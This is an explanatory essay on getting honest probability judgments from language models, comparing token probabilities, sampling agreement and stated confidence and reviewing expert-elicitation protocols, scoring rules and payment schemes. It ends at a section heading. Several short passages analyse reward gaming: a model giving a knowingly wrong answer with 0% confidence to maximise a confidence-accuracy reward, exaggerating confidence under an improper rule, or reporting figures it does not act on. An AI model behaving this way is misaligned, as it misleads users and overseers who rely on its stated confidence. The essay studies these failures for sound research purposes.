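# Eliciting honest probability judgments from language models: what expert elicitation teaches

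## What it means to ask a language model for a probability

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them questions that have no certain answer, like whether a lump is likely to be benign, whether a bill will pass, or whether the chatbot's last reply was right. If the user asks for a probability, the model will usually write one. Engineers, doctors and government agencies have long asked human specialists for probabilities when data were scarce. This practice is called expert elicitation, and half a century of research on it has shown a fair amount about when to trust a specialist's number. We can get several different numbers from a language model, and how far those lessons apply depends partly on which one we use.

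### Three ways to get a number

Take the question "Which river runs through Baghdad?", to which the right answer is the Tigris. The figures in this example are invented.

One way to get a model's probability for an answer is to calculate it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Suppose the model gives 0.50 to "Tig" as the opening token and then 0.98 to "ris". The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.49. Longer answers tend to have lower products simply because they have more factors, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.70 for the same answer.

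Wording causes more trouble than length. If the answer is "Tigris", much of the remaining probability at the first token may be on "The", as in "The Tigris", which is the same answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, objected for this reason that token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, not about the claim itself. The text before the answer also affects the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only what came before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A common way to avoid the wording problem is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

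Another way is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Chat models normally pick each token with some randomness, so ten runs can give ten different replies. If nine of them name the Tigris, in whatever wording, and one names the Euphrates, agreement is 90%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that a confident model should return stable answers. However, a model that has absorbed a falsehood may repeat it in all ten replies. The method also needs ten replies to produce one number.

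One can also ask the model for a probability. If it replies "Tigris, 95%", the 95% is its stated probability, which most papers call verbalized confidence. Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a figure such as "61%" after its answers to arithmetic problems, and reported what they believed was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its answers in words. Asking works with any model that writes text, including commercial ones whose makers don't release token probabilities. It also works for economic forecasts or open scientific questions, where there may be no short answer to count. But the 95% is itself generated text, and it is not guaranteed to match the 0.49 or the nine out of ten.

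In practice, these measures can disagree widely. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three of them in five small Qwen2.5 models: stated confidence, agreement over ten samples, and a signal taken from the models' internal activity. Raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Other methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which the model writes "0." and the researcher then reads the token probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so if the model puts 0.8 on the digit 9 and 0.2 on the digit 8, the result is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93.

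### The world, or the model's own answer

"There is a 30% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow" gives a probability about the world. So does an estimate of the chance that a patient has a particular disease, which Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models to make from clinical information in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). When a model answers "Tigris, 95%", the 95% is the probability it gives that its own answer is right.

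The border between these is not sharp. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) counts even the second kind as a question about the world, since which river runs through Baghdad is a fact outside the model, whoever proposed the answer. The paper uses "a question about the model" only for the chance, before any answer exists, that the model will answer correctly. One can check that chance by sampling answers. If nine in ten are correct, the figure should be 90%, even though the stray answer "Euphrates" has almost no chance of being right. The paper also warns that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than what it knows.

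If you want to score or reward a model's stated probability, whether the model controls the outcome matters more than the philosophical question of what the probability means. A model can't change the weather in Oslo by forecasting it, but it can affect whether its own answer to a question is correct. If the reward depends only on how accurate its stated confidence is, the model can earn full reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%.

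### Three meanings of an honest probability

People who want an honest probability from a model may want it to be *calibrated*, *sincere* or *incentive-compatible*. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely turn out true. A stated probability is sincere if the model's other behaviour relies on the same figure, accurate or not. It is incentive-compatible if stating it maximizes whatever score or reward applies. Each property can hold while the other two fail, as an example about a made-up city shows.

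In this city, 40% of mornings are cloudy. Rain follows 60% of the cloudy mornings and 10% of the clear ones, so it rains on 30% of all days. A model sees the sky each morning, states a chance of rain, and decides whether an outdoor market opens.

Suppose the model states 30% every day and is perfectly calibrated over a year. Yet it shuts the market on cloudy mornings and opens it on clear ones, so its decisions depend on something other than a constant 30%. Stating 60% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones would also lower its average penalty under the Brier score (defined below) from 0.21 to 0.15.

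Now suppose the model states a 90% chance of rain on cloudy mornings and shuts the market even when only a chance that high would justify the loss. Its forecast is sincere, because the model acts on it, but too high, since it rains after only 60% of those mornings. If the model's reward is a rating from users who like firm forecasts, stating 100% would have earned a higher reward.

Finally, suppose the reward is one minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. If a model's decisions rest on a 60% chance of rain, its expected reward is 0.52 for stating 60% and 0.60 for stating 100%. The model states 100% because that report has the highest expected reward, even though it is neither calibrated nor sincere.

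Earlier work has drawn some of these distinctions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated a weather forecast's agreement with the forecaster's judgment from its agreement with the weather, and both from its usefulness to people who act on it. These qualities only partly match the three meanings here, because usefulness in Murphy's sense is the benefit to the user, not what the forecaster earns. Lin and colleagues wrote that calibration "is compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty" because a model could achieve it by copying the figures of a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it did not share. Yamin and colleagues made the converse point that a decision maker can hold badly calibrated beliefs in good faith.

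The term "faithful calibration" can mislead. Some papers use it for agreement between the confidence a model's wording conveys and the model's internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses that this is very different from calibration against facts. It is much closer to sincerity. Whether models are sincere has to be tested by experiment, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models came closer to acting on the figures they state.

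### Scoring a batch of probabilities

Calibration is a property of many answers together. A single "70%" can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, since the event either happens or doesn't. To measure it, researchers sort answers into bins of similar stated probability and compare the average stated figure in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

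ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average stated probability in bin|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, while Kim and Kang used bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which right answers get higher stated probabilities than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so halving them all doesn't change it.

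The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. An answer given a probability of 70% scores 0.09 if it is true and 0.49 if it is false. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher (less negative) is better. The same 70% scores −0.36 if the answer is true and −1.20 if it is false. The two scores differ most at the extremes. Someone who states 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity.

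Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and attaches a probability of 60% to each. All ten fall in one bin, where the average stated probability and the share right are both 0.6, so ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated by the standard test. But all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, and a user can't tell from the probabilities which four answers are wrong. The user could tell if the model gave the same ten answers but attached 90% to the six right ones and 30% to the four wrong ones.

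| Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 90% for the six right, 30% for the four wrong | 0.18 | 1 | 0.042 | −0.21 |

The second set is worse on ECE and far better on everything else. Almost anyone would rather have it.

The Brier score reflects the difference because it measures both qualities. It equals a calibration penalty, minus a term called resolution for how well the forecasts separate cases from one another, plus a term for how unpredictable the questions are as a group. The constant 60% scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the other set scores 0.042 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.042.

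Ghosh and colleagues found nearly this situation in real models. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, the ECE was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement across samples, so stated confidence looked better. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall success rate. The stated figures also seem to have been rescaled before scoring, so the low ECE doesn't show that the raw numbers were good. On a plain 0-to-100 scale, 13,121 of 15,000 raw replies gave a confidence of 90 or more.

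For quantities, such as the length of a river or next year's inflation, people usually ask for an interval instead of a single probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and for 95% intervals it should be 95%. If only 12 of 20 intervals contain the true value, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow. A forecaster can also pass this test without being informative, by giving 19 absurdly wide intervals and one that is certain to miss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated. They propose a score for intervals that accounts for both width and coverage.

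### Why someone who believes 0.7 should say 0.7

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if no other report has a better expected score than one's real probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

A forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and considers reporting some number *r*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)². The squared term is zero at *r* = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.7.

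| Report | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.22 | **0.21** | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −0.69 | −0.63 | **−0.61** | −0.64 | −0.76 | −∞ |
| Expected plain distance (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | **0.30** |

The bottom row uses the unsquared distance from the city example, and it rewards exaggeration all the way to certainty. This is dangerous because the rule looks like a reasonable way to grade a forecast. The Brier row is also quite flat near its best point. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so a fairly small reward for something else, such as sounding confident, could outweigh the difference.

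Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score expects to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The rule can't make that belief accurate. If the real chance is 0.4, a forecaster who believes it is 0.7 will still report 0.7.

### How a chat model is made

Experimenters can pay people by a scoring rule because they can assume people like money. Yamin and colleagues think any such assumption about a language model's preferences is hard to justify. A score can still affect a model through training. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), for example, gives the usual account, in which training has three stages.

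Pretraining adjusts the model, over trillions of tokens of text, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The standard objective is the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, which applies here to token probabilities and not to any percentage the model might write out. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pretrained models gave well-calibrated token probabilities over the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples of prompts and good replies. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces replies, each reply is given a reward, and training makes the kinds of reply that receive high rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the two main sources of reward. One is human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of replies and a second model,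 trained to predict their choices, supplies the reward. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports hiring workers through data platforms for this kind of preference selection. The other source is a rule-based check, in which a program compares the model's reply with a reference answer.

Neither reward is ordinarily a scoring rule for probabilities. A program that checks only whether the river is correct gives the same reward to "Tigris, 51%" as to "Tigris, 99%", and a human rater may well prefer the 99%. Developers rarely publish how these rewards affect calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. The older GPT-4 report did include them, and they showed that calibration got worse after training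 on human feedback.

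## Trials with human experts: protocols, training and payment

People also give different numbers depending on how they are asked. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes small experiments with people attending training courses on the subject. About 180 of them judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales, giving one probability that the number was above 8 million and another that it was above 2 million. The order of the two questions was random. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. This is an example of what psychologists call anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls the next judgment towards it.

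In another exercise, participants planned a taxi ride to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, others a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed, and both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. People who hear "95%" seem to think of a limit that is very likely to hold, without much attention to the figure. This may partly explain why 95% intervals in some studies have contained the truth as little as 65% of the time.

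An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for working around such errors. Four are in wide use.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Delphi, which Dalkey and Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963, keeps the experts apart. Each expert fills in a questionnaire privately. An organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organizer combines the final answers, for example by averaging them.

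Anonymity is meant to stop junior experts from deferring to senior ones, and forceful people from swaying the group whether or not they know more. The summaries include evidence that an expert had overlooked, which counters availability, the tendency to judge by whatever examples come to mind most easily. Because nobody has to agree, there is less pressure towards groupthink, in which a group becomes more confident in a view than its evidence allows.

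Keeping experts apart can make them harder to instruct, though. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi study with full probability distributions relied on detailed written instructions sent by email. According to O'Hagan, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings about four to eight experts together with a trained facilitator, ideally in one room. The order of the steps matters:

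1. Before the meeting, the organizers compile the relevant evidence into a dossier, and the experts add what is missing. With all of it in view, they depend less on what they happen to remember.
2. The experts practise on a training question, since few of them have ever expressed their knowledge as a probability distribution.
3. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. Starting from the extremes counters overconfidence, because people who start from a best estimate tend not to move far enough away from it. The facilitator asks how they would react to news that the truth lay just outside their range. If they could believe it, the range is too narrow.
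4. Each expert privately gives a median (the truth is equally likely to be above or below it) and quartiles, which split each half into equally likely parts. These questions avoid small probabilities such as 5%, which people judge badly. The plausible limits lie on either side of the median, so their anchoring effects should roughly cancel.
5. The facilitator reveals everyone's distributions and leads a discussion of the differences, drawing out quiet members and restraining forceful ones.
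6. The group agrees on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after hearing all this. Nobody has to pretend to be persuaded. The facilitator usually changes the form of the question here, so that the experts don't just haggle over their earlier medians.

The last step depends a good deal on the facilitator's judgment. In a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health, five experts considered how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. As a group they gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although only one had privately given it less than 25%. O'Hagan, who ran the workshop, says the experts had reasons for the lower figure that the written record left out.

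The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) falls somewhere between Delphi and SHELF. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) describe how it is used to estimate the probability of an event in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Each expert researches the question alone and anonymously gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons. The experts then see and discuss the whole group's figures and reasons. During the discussion they "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why the event might or might not happen. This counters overconfidence and the habit of collecting only evidence that fits one's first view. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, which keeps group pressure out of the final number, and the organizer combines these estimates mathematically.

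It's not obvious what lower and upper bounds on the probability of a one-off event mean. Users of IDEA mostly defend the bounds as a way to make people think harder about the best estimate, and the paper says this needs more research. The evidence is better for quantities. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared two ways of asking for an interval. In the usual three-point format, the expert gives limits and a best guess for a fixed confidence level, such as 80%. In their four-step format, the expert gives realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, then says how likely the interval is to contain the truth.

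Across three studies with 21, 24 and 34 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, the participants' 80% intervals contained the truth about 68% of the time. They were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier work. In the two studies that allowed a comparison, the four-step format did better by about 0.6 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

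### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, tests the experts instead of having them discuss their answers as a group. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also some seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The test mainly guards against the client's mistake of trusting a reputation. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, cite research in which neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlated with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts.

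Good seed questions are hard to write. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) prefer quantities from the same field that will become known shortly after the session, such as vaccination rates in an official report due the next month. Past values from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Seed questions should have the same format as the real ones and test how experts handle what they don't know, not how much they remember. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.

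For each question, the expert usually gives three values: a 5th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50th and a 95th. These cut the line into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, the truth should land in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The test statistic measures how far the actual shares depart from those:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the expected share. The sum is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. If an expert's percentiles are right and there are enough independent seed questions, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins.

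The expert's accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would get a T at least this large by chance. Cooke's school calls it "statistical accuracy" or "calibration". It measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, whereas expected calibration error measures how large the miscalibration is.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions, and five true values land in each bin.

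| Where the true value fell | Expected | Observed | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 5 | 0.25 × ln(5 ÷ 1) = 0.402 |
| 5th to 50th | 9 | 5 | 0.25 × ln(5 ÷ 9) = −0.147 |
| 50th to 95th | 9 | 5 | 0.25 × ln(5 ÷ 9) = −0.147 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 5 | 0.25 × ln(5 ÷ 1) = 0.402 |

The terms add up to 0.511, and multiplying by 40 gives T = 20.4, with a p-value of about 0.00014. Half the true values fell outside intervals that should have held 90% of them, which is very unlikely to happen by luck alone. A colleague whose counts were 2, 8, 8 and 2 would have T = 1.8 and a p-value of 0.62.

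An expert could pass this test with very wide intervals, so the model also scores information:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the question's range that bin k takes up. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' percentiles and the truth, extended by 10% at each end. The score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the range, and it rises as the probability becomes more concentrated. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are at 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, while one whose percentiles are at 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages the score over the questions.

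An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score, or zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting combined forecast as if it came from one more expert, and keeps the cutoff with the best score. The final distribution for each question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If the expert in the table had an information score of 2 and the colleague only 1, the products would be 0.00028 and 0.62. The first expert would get about 0.045% of the weight, or none with an accuracy cutoff of 0.05.

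Accuracy dominates the experts' weights because it can vary by orders of magnitude, while the information scores of 322 experts ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81. But Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into small differences in accuracy, even though the weights depend on them. They construct two hypothetical experts who give identical 90% intervals for ten questions and differ only in four medians. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.39, although nobody would call the second badly calibrated.

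### Whether performance weights help

Most experts fail the test of statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that 73% of the 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05, and that fewer than a third of experts in the 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane examined 222 combined distributions, a third of them with equal weights, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. Researchers disagree about how much performance weights improve on a plain average.

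Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the questions they cared about, so they test the weights on held-out seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) ran the largest such test in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, using the 33 later studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. For every split of a study's seed questions, they computed weights from one part and scored the combined forecast on the rest. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting had the better product of accuracy and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001.

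On held-out questions, performance weights gave lower statistical accuracy than equal weights, about three-quarters of the equal-weight value at the 80% split. They won on the combined score because their distributions were about twice as informative. These results give a client little reason to prefer performance weights unless the client wants narrow intervals and will accept slightly worse calibration. The 80% split was also among the most favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke chose it chiefly because weights based on few questions are unstable, but averaging over all split sizes gives 23 wins out of 33 (p = 0.018). The average advantage in the combined score was a factor of 1.44 on held-out questions, against 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights.

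Earlier tests were more mixed. Clemen (2008) removed one seed question at a time and found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then on 40 and found none. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about it. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%.

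Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, made the more basic criticism that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, whereas a typical study has about ten. Cooke (2015), in a reply under the same title, answered that they had ignored the public data on how experts had performed. I think both have a point, because ten questions are far too few to rank good experts but enough to identify one who is wildly overconfident.

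Even that depends on the seed questions being independent, and they often aren't. Analysts tend to use the same indicator in several regions or years. If something unusual moved those values together, they will land in the same bins, and a perfectly calibrated expert will look incompetent. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the standard test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies with related questions, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help much. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25 on the scale Calleo uses, they can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones, however many are added.

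Most of these comparisons use Cooke's own measures. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) instead used the log score to test a Bayesian method of combining experts on 45 of the older studies. The Bayesian method had a 0.999 probability of being better on average than equal weights, but only a 0.66 probability of being better than the classical model. This is indirect evidence that the classical model's performance weights improve on a plain average even by a measure not designed to favour them.

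### Discussion against weighting

SHELF relies on discussion among experts, while the classical model relies on testing them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the use of both methods with the same three specialists, who were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists answered ten seed questions alone and later went through the same ten as a group.

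| Method | Log penalty (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 37.3 | 0.51 | 26.6 |
| Classical model | 36.3 | 0.50 | **14.7** |
| SHELF | **34.9** | **0.64** | 18.8 |

SHELF did best on the two scores based on the whole distribution, and the classical model had the best central estimates. A trial with three people and ten questions can't settle much. SHELF also had the advantage of going second, when the experts had already thought about every question.

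Expert 1, one of the three specialists, disagreed sharply with the others on four questions, all of which asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. The classical model gave this expert a weight of zero, but without those four questions the weight would have been 0.45, the largest of the three. In the group meeting, Expert 1's views on those questions moved closer to the others'. Williams and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar scale may have caused the problem. If so, the discussion corrected a misunderstanding that the weighting had penalized as a lack of expertise.

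Nobody has yet run a comparison large enough to choose between the protocols, as Hanea, Hemming and Nane note. They add that much of the standard advice on facilitators, practice questions and group size comes from experience rather than experiments. They report from the IDEA data that experts stay close to their first answers and change them only when they hear a good reason, and that discussion usually improves the group's judgment.

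### Feedback, training and teams

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated people, and few other groups of experts have come close to their calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined thousands of rain forecasts from Chicago. Across the range of stated probabilities, it rained about as often as the forecasters had predicted. Murphy and Winkler had earlier asked forecasters in Denver for 50% and 75% intervals around the next day's temperatures. The 50% intervals contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% intervals contained it 73% of the time.

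Weather forecasters' record shows that people can be well calibrated. The usual explanation is feedback, since forecasters make the same kind of judgment every day and find out the next day whether it rained. But they also have computer predictions to start from, long records of how often it rains, and years of practice. Nobody assigned them to these conditions at random, so we can't tell from their record how much of their calibration comes from feedback.

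Laboratory studies separate the causes better, though mostly with students. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people detailed feedback after each session of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on calibration with teaching about the subject. The feedback improved people's calibration but not their discrimination (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones), which requires knowledge of the subject. The teaching improved discrimination but also made people more overconfident.

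The largest trial of training with real forecasts is the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training covered common biases, averaging several estimates, and starting from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Both training and teamwork improved calibration and resolution. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters over four years and found that the training, which took about an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

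The project also put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and they did better still. Because these forecasters were chosen for their skill, their results can't show what teamwork would do for an average forecaster. Colson and Cooke see the selection as support for performance weights, since it amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the project could judge people on many resolved questions, while a classical-model study has a dozen.

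### Paying for honest probabilities

Under the classical model, experts who want influence have some reason to be honest, because in the long run they maximize their expected weight by stating their real percentiles. Economists more often pay people by a scoring rule. This works if people care only about the average payment, but most people also care about risk.

Suppose a participant receives $100 minus 100 times the Brier score, and believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% pays $91 if the event happens and $51 if it doesn't, for an average of $79. Reporting 50% pays $75 either way. A cautious person might well give up $4 on average to be sure of the $75, or report a probability between 50% and 70%. If the value of money to that person grows with its square root (a common textbook assumption), the best report is about 65% for a belief of 70%, and about 83% for a belief of 90%. Both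 reports are closer to 50% than the beliefs behind them, so an analyst who took them literally would conclude that the person was less sure than they are.

Binarized scoring rules, which Hossain and Okui (2013) set out in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, keep attitudes to risk from distorting reports. There is a single prize, and the report affects only the chance of winning it. Suppose the prize is $100 and a participant believes the event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives a 91% chance of winning if the event happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't, or 79% overall, and no other report gives a better overall chance. Because the participant ends up with either $100 or nothing, anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning should report 70%, whatever their attitude to risk.

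Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly when the payment rule is designed to reward honesty. They told participants the objective odds of an event and asked for its probability, so the honest answer was known and required no calculation. Some participants also saw exactly how each report would change their chances of winning. These participants gave more false reports than those without the figures, and the false reports leaned towards 50%. In a separate test, the researchers removed the question about beliefs and let people choose among the pairs of winning chances. Each pair gave the chance of winning if the event happened and the chance if it did not. Most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

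The example above suggests why. Lowering the report from 70% to 60% reduces the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, from 79% to 78%, but raises the chance in the bad case from 51% to 64%. The lower report looks better to anyone who doesn't work out the average. The participants were laboratory subjects playing for modest sums, not specialists with a reputation to protect. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that a correct incentive, clearly explained, will produce honest reports, because in this experiment the incentive worked better when participants didn't see how it worked.

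### Claims to test on language models

A language model has no reputation to defend and may not share the causes of human error, so we can't assume that any of these findings apply to models. But most of them can be tested in experiments that cost much less to run on models than on people.

1. Asking for a lower limit, an upper limit, a best guess and only then a confidence level gives coverage closer to the stated level than asking directly for a 90% interval. The test needs the same model, the same questions and enough of them to detect a modest effect.
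2. Thresholds act as anchors. A model that first gives the probability that a quantity exceeds a high threshold will then give higher probabilities for a lower one than a model that starts with the lower one.
3. Looking for reasons why an answer might be wrong reduces overconfidence. The claim fails if it lowers every stated probability by the same amount, right answers included, since a simple rescaling could do that.
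4. Discussion helps when the participants know different things. Several copies of one model should therefore gain little from it beyond what averaging their separate answers would give.
5. Accuracy on seed questions predicts accuracy on new questions from the same field, well enough for weighted panels to beat equal averages on a proper score. Researchers have already applied Cooke-style weights to panels of models, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026). Models can answer thousands of seed questions, which removes the worst shortage in human studies. But a model may have read the answers during training, and then the questions test its memory. Questions about events after its training data ends avoid that.
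6. Feedback on past calibration improves calibration without improving discrimination, and the gain shrinks as new questions become less like the practice ones.
7. Describing the scoring rule in the prompt does not make stated probabilities more accurate, and may push them towards 50%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's design carries over almost unchanged: tell the model the odds, ask for the probability, and vary only whether the prompt explains the reward.

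## When a scoring rule makes the true probability the best report

The participants in Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's experiment gave false reports even though the payment rule made truthful reporting the best strategy. Many other payment rules don't, and one can prove mathematically which ones do. Statisticians worked this out decades ago for events that the forecaster can't affect, such as the weather. A language model that picks its own answer and then states its confidence in it is a different case, and much of the work on it dates from 2025 and 2026.

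The formulas below treat every score as a reward, so higher is better. The Brier reward is the negative of the Brier score.

### Convex curves and their tangents

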